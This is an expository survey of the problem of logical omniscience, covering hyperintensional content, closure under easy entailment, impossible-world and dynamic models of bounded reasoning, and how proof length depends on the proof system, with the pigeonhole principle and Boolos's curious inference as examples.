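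The remaining choice is to cut the series in a few places. If the first cut comes after the tenth equation, then the first and tenth equations have the same content but the tenth and eleventh do not, even though the tenth and eleventh are much more obviously equivalent. Bjerring and Schwarz also reject the suggestion that the cuts are merely vague. They argue that some pairs of sentences determinately have the same content, and that one can build the series entirely from such pairs. Determinate sameness of content is also transitive, so the contradiction returns.

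Schwarz raised an earlier form of the problem in *A puzzle about belief reports*. Someone who believes that Caesar conquered Gaul also believes that Gaul was conquered by Caesar, and such small changes do not ordinarily affect whether a belief report is true. But many small changes can add up to a large one. A person may believe that 237 × 78 = 18,286 without believing that 0 = 1, although the first equation is false (the product is 18,486) and a series of easy transformations leads from it to the second. Schwarz answers that "believes" relates a person to something as fine-grained as the sentence itself. Whether a report is true then depends on several factors, weighted by context, such as whether the person would assent to the sentence or a close translation of it, and whether the person acts as people who assent to it usually do.

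The one-way relation has a similar problem. Possible-worlds models order propositions by strength. For example, the proposition that Bob is in Rome is more specific than the proposition that he is in Italy. Bjerring and Schwarz observe that this order is lost if A counts as more specific than B only when B obviously follows from A, because obvious entailment is not transitive.

They leave theorists two options. One is to stop assigning contents to sentences and study relations between sentences directly, in which case it does not matter whether the relations are transitive. The other is to accept contents that are implausibly coarse or fine and explain away the evidence against them. They think the second option would work best for someone who gave up the assumption that "Euclid believed that …" simply relates Euclid to the content of the sentence that follows.

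### Doing without transitivity

In direct reply, Bjerring and Skipper's *Hyperintensional semantics* proposes that Frege's criterion should capture indistinguishability of content, which need not be transitive, rather than sameness of content. Their example is the sequence A, A ∧ A and (A ∧ A) ∧ (A ∧ A). By their count, each is indistinguishable from the next at n = 2, but the first is distinguishable from the last. As n grows without limit, the relation becomes equivalence under a priori reasoning of any length, which is transitive.

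They still assign a content to each sentence. A *scenario* is a set of sentences from which no explicit contradiction follows within n steps. If modus ponens is available, the set containing A, "if A then B" and "not B" is a scenario at n = 0 but not at n = 1. A sentence is true at a scenario if it follows from the scenario within n steps, and its content is the function that gives its truth value at every scenario. Two sentences are indistinguishable when the biconditional between them is true at all scenarios.

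These functions are much finer-grained than the relation. Take n = 2 and the scenario whose only member is (A ∧ r) ∧ s. A can be derived from it in two steps, but A ∧ A takes three, so A is true at this scenario and A ∧ A is not. The two sentences have different functions even though they are indistinguishable. On this reply, then, contents are very fine-grained, and a relation between sentences explains why A and A ∧ A seem to say the same thing. This is close to the first of Bjerring and Schwarz's options. It answers their argument but does not restore propositions as classes of recognisably equivalent sentences.

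A relation of likeness has some independent support. Hornischer (2017), in *Hyperintensionality and Synonymy*, notes that people sometimes think of synonyms as identical in meaning and sometimes only as very similar, and similarity need not be transitive. His example comes from a Monty Python sketch that lists many ways to say that a parrot is dead, so Berto and Hornischer call a series like Bjerring and Schwarz's a "dead parrot" series. They are less confident than Bjerring and Skipper that giving up transitivity is the answer. They cite Hannes Leitgeb's result that an intransitive account cannot satisfy even a minimal principle of compositionality, the idea that the content of a complex sentence depends on the contents of its parts.

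The small system with three rules shows how the conflict arises. At n = 1, p is equivalent to ¬¬p, and q to ¬¬q. Replacing p in p ∨ q takes one step, and replacing q as well takes another, so p ∨ q and ¬¬p ∨ ¬¬q are two steps apart. Replacing both parts with 1-step equivalents therefore gives a formula that is not 1-step equivalent to the original. We could combine the two replacements only if the relation were transitive. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning. It is less serious for a theory of what a bounded reasoner should recognise, since someone can rightly find each of two changes trivial and still need to think about both together.

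### Enlarging the relation until it is transitive

The *transitive closure* of n-step equivalence is the smallest transitive relation that contains it. It counts two sentences as equivalent whenever a chain of n-step equivalences connects them, and so sorts sentences into classes. In the system with three rules, this relation is provable equivalence in R for every n from 1 upwards, so a limit of two steps produces the same classes as a limit of two hundred. Every proof there is a chain of formulas, each one step from the next in both directions, so a chain connects any two formulas that the rules can prove equivalent. Conversely, by the triangle inequality, finitely many links of finite length add up to a proof. The classes need not be those of logical equivalence. For example, p and p ∨ p are logically equivalent, but no chain connects them, because none of the three rules changes the number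 of letters.

Rules that work in only one direction need more care. Under conjunction elimination and conjunction introduction, one-step equivalence leads from p ∧ q only to repetitions such as (p ∧ q) ∧ (p ∧ q), never to q ∧ p, because extracting p alone loses q and no single step recovers it.

The result also holds for any such R and any n ≥ 1 if the relation connects sets of sentences and the reasoner keeps every line she has written. Suppose R proves B from A and A from B. The reasoner starts with {A} and adds the lines of the proof of B one at a time, then those of the proof of A from B. Each enlarged set follows from the previous one in a single step, and the previous set follows from the enlarged one in zero steps, since it is a subset. If she starts with {B} and adds the two proofs in the opposite order, she reaches the same final set. A chain of one-step equivalences therefore connects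 {A} to {B}, however long the two proofs are, and beliefs that must grow by every available step grow along such chains.

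## Why closure under short proofs leads back to omniscience

A set of beliefs is *closed* under one-step entailment if it contains everything that one application of a rule yields from its members. This looks like a modest thing to ask of a competent reasoner, but three assumptions turn it into full omniscience:

1. Every single application of a rule in R is easy.
2. The agent believes every easy consequence of her beliefs.
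3. R is complete, so that whenever some premises entail a conclusion, a finite proof in R leads from them to it.

Bjerring and Skipper show this by following a proof line by line. Suppose the agent believes some premises that together entail B. By the third assumption, R contains a proof of B from them. Call the lines after the premises L₁, …, Lₘ, where Lₘ is B. One application of a rule yields L₁ from the premises, so L₁ is an easy consequence of her beliefs, and she believes it. Now suppose she believes every line before Lᵢ. One application of a rule yields Lᵢ from some of those lines, so she believes Lᵢ too. By induction, she believes every line, including B.

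The closure requirement also applies to the beliefs it produces. If Nora believes her four statements, she must believe that Ann will miss the meeting. She must then believe that the committee has no quorum, and then that the vote moves to March. In the same way, a number theorist who believes the axioms must believe every theorem, however long its proof. This holds for any n of at least 1, because closure under n-step entailment includes closure under one-step entailment.

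Rasmussen (2015), who published later papers as Skipper, gives the argument in reverse in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, starting with someone who believes the premises but not the conclusion. Every proof then has a first line that she does not believe, and a single rule yields that line from things she does believe. Anyone who is not omniscient therefore has at least one such gap, which Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, calls an *epistemic oversight*.

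Dropping the third assumption is of limited help, because the agent still believes everything that R can prove. Someone who reasons only by modus ponens, and who believes p₁ and the thousand conditionals p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃, ..., p₁₀₀₀ → p₁₀₀₁, must also believe p₁₀₀₁. Duc argues in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* that closure under any set of rules, however weak, may still be too much for some agents, and that real people do not think in one fixed pattern.

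### Wandering minds, divided minds and impossible worlds

Jago defends the second assumption, which may seem the obvious one to reject, by arguing that people believe more than they consciously consider. Someone making plans for next week believes that the world will not end before then, although the thought has not crossed her mind. Likewise, a person writing out a proof may believe the next line even if she loses concentration and never considers it. Jago's test for belief, which he grants is fallible, is whether an attentive and sincere person would assent if asked, and easy consequences seem to pass it.

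Another suggestion is that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments. David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments that he never used all at once. Jago accepts that this describes many cases, but not proofs. A person can have all her premises on the page in front of her and still not see most of what follows. If she joins them into one conjunction, they are all in the same fragment, and the theory implies that she immediately believes every consequence, so that proving a theorem would take no more work than conjoining the axioms.

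A third approach, which Hintikka proposed in 1975, adds *impossible worlds*, where the laws of logic can fail, to his possible-worlds model. If they can fail in any way, the agent need not believe even the simplest consequences of her beliefs. If the worlds obey some weaker logic, she is omniscient in that logic. Bjerring and Skipper add that a weaker logic is the wrong explanation of her limits, since a program that generates proofs in classical propositional logic reasons classically but never reaches most of those proofs.

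The natural compromise, requiring each impossible world to contain every easy consequence of what it contains, still leads to omniscience. The induction works for worlds exactly as it does for beliefs, so these worlds contain every consequence of what they contain. Rasmussen finds the same problem in theories on which people know only what they are aware of. If awareness extends to every easy consequence of what someone is aware of, it extends to every consequence.

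Bjerring had earlier proved a different theorem, which does not assume closure. It concerns *maximal* worlds, which contain either A or "not A" for every sentence A. He asked whether such a world could be inconsistent without being blatantly so, where a blatant inconsistency is one that a single step exposes. None can. A maximal set has a truth assignment that makes all its members true if it meets two conditions:

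- it contains A exactly when it does not contain ¬A;
- it contains A → B exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

An inconsistent maximal set must break one of these conditions. If it breaks the first, it contains both A and ¬A. If it breaks the second, there are two cases. Either it contains A, A → B and ¬B, and one use of modus ponens yields a contradiction, or it contains ¬(A → B) together with ¬A or B. In the second case, Bjerring allows a rule that takes ¬(A → B) to A and ¬B in one step, which also yields a contradiction.

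This theorem does not apply to worlds that leave some questions open, but such worlds can contain a subtle inconsistency only if they omit easy consequences of their members. Bjerring's example of a subtle inconsistency is the set containing A, B, A → (B → C) and ¬C, which takes two uses of modus ponens to expose. The set is not closed, because it lacks B → C, an easy consequence of its members.

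### Credences along a chain

Suppose that credence may never fall across a one-step entailment. If one step leads from A to S₁, another from S₁ to S₂, and so on to B, then

P(A) ≤ P(S₁) ≤ P(S₂) ≤ … ≤ P(B).

Credence in B must therefore not be lower than credence in A, however long the chain between them. Skipper and Bjerring conclude that restricting the probability axioms to easy entailments does not weaken them, because a reasoner who respects all the easy entailments must respect all the others too.

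Each link in such a chain has to follow from the previous link alone, but modus ponens needs two earlier lines. One way around this is to carry earlier results along in a conjunction. The chain starts with the conjunction of Nora's four statements, in which she has credence 0.8. The next three links add, in turn, that Ann will miss the meeting, that the committee has no quorum, and that the vote moves to March. The final link keeps only the claim that the vote moves to March. If each of these four steps is easy, her credence in that claim must be at least 0.8.

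Allowing some slack at each step would prevent the collapse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that credence may fall by at most a small amount ε at each easy step. A chain of k steps from A to B then requires P(B) ≥ P(A) − kε. The table gives the lowest credence Nora may have at each point.

| Link in the chain | No slack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four statements | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
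| … and Ann misses the meeting | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| … and there is no quorum | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| … and the vote moves to March | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| The vote moves to March | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

With ε at 0.1, Nora's credence of 0.4 is just permissible, and an entailment ten steps long imposes no constraint. With ε at 0.01, her credence is too low, and an entailment must be a hundred steps long before it imposes no constraint. So the rule is stricter about short proofs than long ones, as a measure of proof complexity should be. But when ε is 0.1, it also lets someone be 80 per cent confident of "p and q" and only 70 per cent confident of p, which is the sort of mistake the standard was meant to forbid.

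### Proofs that use temporary assumptions

The induction works only if every line of the proof follows from things the agent believes. Many textbook systems have rules that do not meet this condition. To prove "if p then q" by *conditional proof*, one supposes p, derives q, and then withdraws the supposition. The agent may believe neither p nor q. Bjerring and Skipper think it does not matter whether R is a system of this kind, but the induction as they give it covers only systems whose rules lead from beliefs to beliefs.

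Some complete systems do have this property. One for propositional logic has modus ponens as its only rule and three patterns of axiom:

- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- (¬B → ¬A) → (A → B)

Every line of a proof in this system follows from the premises, so the collapse applies to anyone who finds modus ponens and all instances of the three patterns easy. Probably no one does, because the second pattern takes most people some thought even when A, B and C are single letters, and they can also be formulas of any length.

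One can also rewrite a proof with suppositions so that each line states the suppositions it depends on. If the proof derives q under the supposition p, the new line is "if p then q", which a person can believe without believing p. Modus ponens under a supposition s becomes a rule for inferring "if s then B" from "if s then A" and "if s then (if A then B)". The induction then works again if these longer rules are still easy, which is plausible for one supposition but much less so for eight. A theorist could reject the first assumption by counting steps under many suppositions as hard. Depth-bounded logics develop this idea by limiting how many suppositions a proof may nest.

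### Uncertain premises

Closure also fails for a reason unrelated to limited reasoning. Suppose that believing something means having a credence of at least 0.9 in it. Nora's credence is 0.95 in each of her four statements and 0.8 in their conjunction, so she believes each statement but not the conjunction. This is not a fault in her reasoning, because each statement adds its own 5 per cent of doubt, and a logically omniscient person could have the same credences. On this view of belief, the second assumption is false whenever a rule combines several uncertain lines.

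Credences themselves still collapse, even under Field's inequality, which allows for such doubt. Apply it to the axiomatic system above, counting each axiom and each use of modus ponens as obvious. Each axiom must then have credence 1. Modus ponens applied to two certain lines gives a conclusion with credence at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every tautology therefore has credence 1. If A entails B, then "if A then B" is a tautology, and one more use of modus ponens gives

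P(B) ≥ P(A) + 1 − 1 = P(A).

This is the orthodox rule for every entailment, obvious or not. Field avoids this result because his constraint applies only to statements that are in question.

### From what she believes to what she can infer

Suppose Nora has never thought about Ann but, if asked, would answer at once that Ann will miss the meeting. Jago thinks this readiness shows that she already believes it. Bjerring and Skipper think she doesn't believe it yet, and that the question prompts her to infer it. They can therefore reject closure and still recognise Nora's ability to draw easy inferences, which is what made closure attractive.

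Duc had taken this line in the 1990s. He argued that knowing a law of logic is not like knowing a fact about the world, since it consists in being able to use the law to draw conclusions. An agent who knows the premises of an inference does not automatically know its conclusion. She comes to know it by a mental action. Duc therefore wanted the axioms of a logic of knowledge to have the form "if the agent knows the premises, and thinks hard enough, she will know the conclusion". For modus ponens this becomes

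KA ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨MP⟩KB,

where K means "the agent knows that" and ⟨MP⟩ means "after some use of modus ponens".

Duc's later system, as Rasmussen describes it, uses a single operator ⟨F⟩ to mean "after some course of reasoning". For every theorem A, the system proves ⟨F⟩KA but not KA. The agent is therefore not omniscient, but she can come to know any theorem by reasoning. However, ⟨F⟩ does not measure how much reasoning is needed. It applies equally to a tautology with a one-line proof and one that needs a million lines, so it cannot distinguish easy entailments from hard ones.

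Rasmussen gives each rule its own operator and adds the missing measure, a whole number for the time the rule takes. If an agent knows ¬¬A and A → B, the system proves that she can come to know A ∧ B by eliminating the double negation, using modus ponens and joining the results. If those rules take 1, 2 and 1 units of time, the whole inference takes 4. The rules need not be complete or equally hard, which makes this measure more flexible than a count of steps.

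His axioms also assume that the agent forgets nothing and that the facts do not change while she thinks. One axiom is too strong for its intended meaning. Under this axiom, if X is true after one course of reasoning and Y is true after another, both are true after the two in succession. Either course may be empty. Suppose the agent does not know p now but would know it after using modus ponens. If X is "she knows p" and Y is "she does not know p", then X is true after the modus ponens and Y is true after an empty course, so the axiom implies that after the modus ponens she both knows p and does not know it. Restricting the axiom to statements that reasoning cannot make false would be safer.

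Bjerring and Skipper put the same idea into a model with worlds. They place no logical conditions on impossible worlds. An *n-expansion* of an impossible world is a world that keeps all its sentences and may add others that follow from them within n steps. A world containing only p → q and ¬q has one 1-expansion that adds ¬p and another that adds ¬q ∧ ¬q. They represent reasoning by replacing every world compatible with the agent's beliefs with one of its n-expansions. The formula ⟨n⟩Bp, read "after some n steps of reasoning the agent believes p", is true if some such replacement puts p in every world.

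So if Nora's beliefs n-step entail q, she can come to believe q in n steps. She need not believe it beforehand, and no induction forces her to, because each further step requires more reasoning. If someone asked her about Ann, then about the quorum and then about the vote, she could answer each question after one more step, for a total of three.

The operator ⟨n⟩ covers somewhat more than what an agent can infer from her beliefs. Suppose just two worlds are compatible with an agent's beliefs, one containing only p ∧ r and the other only p ∧ s. No sentence is in both, so she believes nothing. Yet p follows in one step in each world, so ⟨1⟩Bp is true. She could reach p by considering the two cases separately, but she has no belief from which to infer it.

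### Credence and available reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring extend the model to credences by giving each world a probability. The agent's credence in A is the total probability of the worlds that contain A. When she reasons, each world passes its probability on to the n-expansion that replaces it. Nora's credences fit this model exactly:

- One world, with probability 0.4, contains her four statements, their conjunction and the March vote.
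- Another, also with probability 0.4, contains the four statements and their conjunction but not the March vote.
- Four further worlds, with probability 0.05 each, each lack a different one of the four statements and contain neither the conjunction nor the March vote.

Her credence is then 0.95 in each statement, 0.8 in the conjunction and 0.4 in a March vote. Three uses of modus ponens add the March vote to the second world, which raises her credence in that vote to 0.8. Her credence rises no further because the March vote cannot be derived from the statements in the remaining worlds.

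The general theorem is that if A n-step entails B and a reasoner's credence in A is x, then there is a sequence of n reasoning steps after which her credence in B is at least x. She can also become certain of any tautology that has a proof of at most n steps. Before she does this reasoning, her credences need not respect any entailment.

Because a world can contain A and B without containing "A and B", the usual definition of the credence in A given B, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B, no longer makes sense. Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the probability of the worlds that contain both A and B by the probability of the worlds that contain B. Bayes' theorem, which relates the credence in A given B to the credence in B given A, still follows.

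They also lose the principle that the worlds where "A and B" is true are exactly those where A is true and B is true. Their substitute includes the claim that if A and B are each within n steps of a world, their conjunction is within n + 1. This bound is too low. From a world containing a ∧ x and b ∧ y, it takes one step to reach a and one to reach b, but three to reach a ∧ b. In general the bound should be 2n + 1, as the rule for adding up steps in their earlier paper implies.

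Skipper and Bjerring also make a smaller slip. They assume finitely many worlds but require an impossible world for every inconsistent or incomplete set of sentences, and there are infinitely many such sets. One can repair this by allowing infinitely many worlds but giving only finitely many of them positive probability.

Skipper and Bjerring report a more serious objection from Francesco Berto and Mark Jago, that the model describes what agents can infer, whereas a theory of rationality should describe what they ought to infer. The model has a second operator, [n], for what is true after any n steps of reasoning. But doing nothing counts as one way of using n steps, so an agent has a given credence after any n steps exactly when she already has it. The model does not distinguish Nora, who ought to work out what happens to the vote, from Omar, who has no reason to.

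Skipper and Bjerring answer that, if people ought to do only what they can do, the model at least shows which inferences nobody may demand of them. They also doubt that a formal theory should specify which of the available inferences someone ought to make, any more than it should specify which available evidence she ought to collect, and they appeal to Harman's warning against cluttering the mind with trivialities. These answers are reasonable, but they mean that a requirement to reach a conclusion must come from something other than how easy the conclusion is to reach, such as Dogramaci's condition that the reasoner ought to consider the question.

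### Oversights that are never determinate

Jago wants to preserve the idea that a rational person does not miss easy consequences. Since the collapse shows that she must miss some, he argues that it is never determinate that she has missed a particular one. He compares a long proof to a series of colour samples that runs from red to orange in tiny steps. Some sample must be the last red one, but nobody can say which. Similarly, in a proof from premises that someone knows to a conclusion that she does not, some line must be the first she does not know, but Jago holds that nobody can rationally assert which line it is.

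His model ranks impossible worlds by how hard their contradictions are to find. A world represents some sentences as true and some as false, and may represent others as neither. Its rank is the number of points in the smallest proof that things could not be as the world represents them, in a certain system of tree-shaped proofs. A world that represents A as both true and false has rank 1, and a world with no contradiction has infinite rank. A rational person could not take a world seriously as a possibility if its rank is too low, though the cut-off is vague.

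A conclusion is a trivial consequence at level n if a proof of size at most n exposes any world that represents the premises as true and the conclusion as false. These are the lowest levels at which some familiar inferences are trivial:

| Premises | Conclusion | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A | 2 |
| A → B, A | B | 3 |
| A ∨ B, ¬A | B | 4 |
| A → B, ¬B | ¬A | 5 |
| ¬(A ∧ B) | ¬A ∨ ¬B | 7 |

A world that represents the premises as true may omit a trivial conclusion. For example, one world might represent that it is windy and snowing without representing that it is snowing. Without such omissions, the worlds would be closed under trivial consequence, which would lead back to omniscience.

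These silences also cause the indeterminacy. For Jago, which worlds are compatible with a person's knowledge is partly unsettled. If none of those worlds represents A as false, one acceptable way of settling the matter removes the impossible worlds that are silent about A. If A is a trivial consequence of what she determinately knows, she knows A on that way of settling it, though perhaps not on others, so it is never determinate that she fails to know A. Jago says he does not want to write this result into the model by hand, but his model includes a way of removing silent worlds for every sentence, which comes close to doing so.

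Bjerring and Skipper accept that everyone has oversights but deny that they must be indeterminate. They think the comparison with colours begs the question, because only someone who already thought oversights were indeterminate would find it impossible to identify the line where knowledge ends. They also object that indeterminacy does not explain behaviour. When Nora is asked whether Ann will miss the meeting, an ability to use modus ponens explains why she says "yes", but indeterminacy about whether she believes it does not. And if a person correctly answers a series of questions about all the easy consequences of her beliefs, each answer is good evidence that she believes that consequence, yet the collapse shows that she did not believe them all. Jago would have to say that some of this evidence disappears during the questioning, whereas on the dynamic account she acquires the beliefs as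 she answers.

Their counterexample is a simple artificial agent that believes only p₁ and the conditionals p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and that can use modus ponens exactly once. The agent is not omniscient, so it must have an oversight, which can only be p₂, its only easy consequence. Jago could reply that the agent already believes p₂, because it would assent if asked. But then p₃ is one step from its beliefs, and it would not assent to p₃, since reaching p₃ takes two uses of modus ponens, so p₃ is now the determinate oversight. Vagueness about what a human can work out may protect Jago's view in ordinary cases, but it does not help with a reasoner whose limits are exact.

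Jago's view also makes it hard to criticise anyone for missing something easy. In Christensen's example, Kelly does not conclude from her beliefs about grizzly cubs that she is in danger, and this seems a definite mistake. If she determinately knows the premises, Jago has to say that nobody can rationally assert that she fails to know the conclusion. He could reply that her failure to draw the conclusion casts doubt on whether she determinately knows the premises. But on that reply, the more obvious an oversight is, the less we can say the person knew to begin with.

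## How proof length depends on the proof system

Limiting what a reasoner can infer avoids the collapse, but which inferences fall within the limit depends on the choice of unit and rules. The four-step route from a conditional to its contrapositive becomes a single step if contraposition is a rule, so a reasoner limited to three steps has to recognise the equivalence only if the system has that rule. A three-step difference may be too small to matter much, but some conclusions have a proof of a page or two in one system and, in another, only proofs too long for anyone to write down.

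### Steps, symbols and repeated lines

Even with the rules fixed, a proof's length depends on what one counts and on whether the proof may use the same line twice. Suppose the premise is p and the only rule joins two lines with "and". Joining p to itself gives p ∧ p, joining that line to itself gives (p ∧ p) ∧ (p ∧ p), and after ten steps the last line contains 1,024 copies of p. In a *tree-like* proof, each line supports only one later step, so each half of every conjunction needs its own derivation.

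| | Steps | Symbols, not counting brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Lines can be reused | 10 | 4,083 |
| Tree-like | 1,023 | 20,481 |

The tree-like count suits a reasoner who keeps no notes and must rederive an intermediate result each time she needs it. A reasoner with pencil and paper can look back at the earlier result. In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, Cook and Reckhow (1979) allow reuse because a proof that has derived a formula from some assumptions should not have to derive it again.

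Buss (1987) considers the number of symbols more relevant than the number of lines in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*. A proof always has at least as many symbols as lines, but Krajíček and Pudlák (1988) point out in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs* that it is much harder to say how many symbols a proof with a given number of lines might need.

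Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies programs that read each other's source code and search for proofs, up to a fixed length, that the other will cooperate. He measures proof length in characters rather than lines. He argues that calling a proof three lines long is not very informative if its first line is too long to fit on any physical computer. He also lets proofs introduce abbreviations, partly because real theorem-proving software uses them to save memory. Abbreviations can shorten a proof enormously. For example, a number with a million digits has to appear in full only once.

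### Proof systems and simulation

Cook and Reckhow define proof systems broadly enough to cover any method of proving tautologies. A proof system is a function f from strings of symbols to tautologies. A computer must be able to calculate f in polynomial time, and every tautology must be the value of f for some string. If f(w) = A, then w is a proof of A. For a textbook system, f checks w line by line and returns the last line if every step is correct. Otherwise, f returns some fixed tautology, such as "p or not p".

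Truth tables fit this definition because checking a table takes time polynomial in its length, even though the table is exponentially longer than the formula. Krajíček's *The Cook-Reckhow definition* gives less familiar examples. One can write 1 for true and 0 for false, turn "p or not q or r" into the equation (1 − p)q(1 − r) = 0, and show by algebra that a set of such equations has no solution. One can also count as a proof of A any proof, in a suitable mathematical theory, that A is a tautology.

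The definition of a proof system does not require the steps to be small or natural. If a tautology's shortest proof in a textbook system has a million lines, we can add that tautology to the system as an axiom. The result is still a proof system, and the tautology now has a one-line proof.

Cook and Reckhow compare proof systems by asking whether one can prove the same tautologies as the other without making the proofs much longer. System f *simulates* system g if, for every g-proof of a tautology, f has a proof of the same tautology whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the g-proof. If an algorithm can also translate g-proofs into such f-proofs in polynomial time, then f *p-simulates* g.

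Ordinary textbook systems p-simulate each other. Cook and Reckhow call a system a *Frege system* if it has finitely many sound rules and axiom patterns that together derive every propositional consequence of any premises. Replacing each use of a rule with a derivation of that rule in a second Frege system translates a proof from the first system into the second. For example, replacing each use of contraposition with the earlier four-step derivation turns a proof of L steps into one of at most 4L steps. Because there are only finitely many rules, the inserted derivations have a maximum length, so the number of lines grows by at most a constant factor.

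Systems with temporary assumptions, called *natural deduction* systems, need a different translation. Removing a single assumption can double the length of a proof, so removing m nested assumptions one at a time could multiply it by 2ᵐ. Cook and Reckhow avoid this by removing them all at once, rewriting each line to state the assumptions it depends on. Proof sizes in Frege and natural deduction systems are therefore the same up to a polynomial.

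### The pigeonhole principle

Some proof systems that people use in practice do not agree in this way. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which hardly anyone doubts: if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. To state this in propositional logic for particular numbers of pigeons and holes, let the letter x(i, j) mean that pigeon i is in hole j. One set of *clauses*, which are disjunctions of letters and negated letters, states that each pigeon is in some hole. Another set states that no two pigeons are in the same hole, with one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons. The clauses cannot all be true, and the tautology is the statement that at least one of them is false.

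| | 4 pigeons, 3 holes | 11 pigeons, 10 holes |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 4 × 3 = 12 | 11 × 10 = 110 |
| Clauses placing each pigeon | 4 | 11 |
| Clauses keeping pairs apart | 3 × 6 = 18 | 10 × 55 = 550 |
| Clauses in total | 22 | 561 |
| Rows in the truth table | 4,096 | about 1.3 × 10³³ |

*Resolution* has a single rule, which derives "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x". A *refutation* shows that the original clauses contradict each other by deriving the empty clause, which contains nothing that could be true. With two pigeons and one hole, the clauses are x(1, 1), x(2, 1) and "not x(1, 1) or not x(2, 1)". Resolving the third with the first leaves "not x(2, 1)", and resolving that with the second leaves the empty clause.

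Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, state the bound in exponential form: for some fixed δ > 0, every refutation for n + 1 pigeons and n holes takes at least 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough.

Their proof uses a game devised by Pavel Pudlák. A defendant claims to have fitted n + 1 pigeons into n holes. A prosecutor asks whether particular pigeons are in particular holes, notes the answers, and may cross out notes he no longer needs. He wins when his notes put two pigeons in one hole or leave a pigeon with no hole. He follows an instruction book with a page for every set of notes he might have. Reading a resolution refutation backwards gives such a book, with at most two pages for each clause.

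The prosecutor can win any single trial with at most n(n + 1) questions, but his book must cover every course a trial might take. The defendant secretly assigns n/4 of the pigeons to holes at random. His answers then force the prosecutor to have detailed notes on n/4 pigeons at once before winning. Any one page of such notes fits only a tiny fraction of the random assignments, so the book needs exponentially many pages. Nordström and de Rezende conclude that resolution cannot count.

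Textbook systems allow much shorter proofs. Cook and Reckhow began with an argument that removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. They move any pigeon in the last hole to the last pigeon's hole, then remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If no two pigeons shared a hole before, none do now. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which they must share, contradicting the assumption that no two pigeons share a hole.

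A Frege proof can follow this argument in a number of lines proportional to n⁴, but the formulas in those lines grow with each removal. "Pigeon i is now in hole j" means "pigeon i was in hole j, or it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j", so each removal replaces one letter with three. Going from eleven pigeons to two takes nine removals, so a single letter can expand into a formula with 3⁹ = 19,683 letters. The number of symbols in the proof therefore grows exponentially with n.

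An *extended Frege system* solves this problem by letting a proof abbreviate any formula with a new letter, so the proof can name each new arrangement of the pigeons. Cook and Reckhow's proof in such a system uses a number of symbols proportional to n⁵. Haken notes that resolution also has polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle if it can introduce new letters.

Changing the proof system can have much the same effect as changing the unit in which length is measured. Krajíček explains that the number of symbols in the smallest extended Frege proof, which can use abbreviations, is roughly proportional to the number of steps in the shortest ordinary Frege proof plus the length of the formula.

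For some years, ordinary Frege systems seemed unable to do this efficiently. Then, "contrary to expectations", Buss found Frege proofs of polynomial size that use no abbreviations. He writes formulas that give, in binary, the number of holes occupied by the first pigeon, by the first two, and so on. The proof shows that this number rises with each pigeon, so n + 1 pigeons occupy more than n holes, which is impossible. To keep the formulas short, he uses a technique from circuit design that adds many numbers while postponing the carrying. He estimates that the proof's size is at most proportional to n²⁰. *Quasipolynomial Size Proofs* (2015) showed that Cook and Reckhow's own argument can also be turned into Frege proofs far smaller than exponential, though somewhat larger than polynomial.

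People who find the principle obvious probably do something more like Buss's proof than a search through possible arrangements. They see that eleven is more than ten, or imagine filling the holes one by one and having a pigeon left over. Either way, they use an idea that applies to any number of pigeons. Resolution has no short way to express this idea, because every line of a resolution proof is a list of claims about particular pigeons and holes.

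The way the problem is presented also matters. If someone printed the 561 clauses in random order, with arbitrary letters and no mention of pigeons, few readers would notice that they could not all be true. A reasoner might therefore be at fault for doubting the sentence about pigeons but not for doubting the formula. A measure of proof length must start from the sentence as the reasoner understands it and allow proofs that use concepts such as number.

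### How a new concept can shorten a proof

A more extreme example is George Boolos's "A Curious Inference", published in 1987. It has five premises, which are easier to read with ordinary numerals than in Boolos's notation:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
- 1 has the property D.
- If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. The first three premises define a function f that grows extremely quickly. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, each the exponent of the one below. f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

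The conclusion follows from the premises in first-order logic, where "all" and "some" range only over individual things. One derivation starts at 1 and applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Shorter derivations exist, but Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, calls even the shortest "astronomically huge". For the system that Boolos considered, Ketland gives a lower bound of about f(4, 4) symbols.

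In second-order logic, where "all" and "some" can also range over sets of things, a derivation takes a page or two. A number is defined as anything that belongs to every set that contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. One can then prove that f always takes two numbers to a number, so f(5, 5) is a number. The things that have D form such a set, so f(5, 5) has D. *Some more curious inferences* attributes this short derivation to the comprehension scheme, which supplies a set for each condition one can state. These sets contain only individual things, so Russell's contradiction does not arise.

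Most people who understand the premises can follow the second-order argument. If we count the symbols in a first-order proof, no physical creature could be expected to recognise the entailment, but it could be an exercise for students if we count those in a second-order proof. The entailment is the same in both cases, and second-order logic adds only the ability to define "number" and reason about it.

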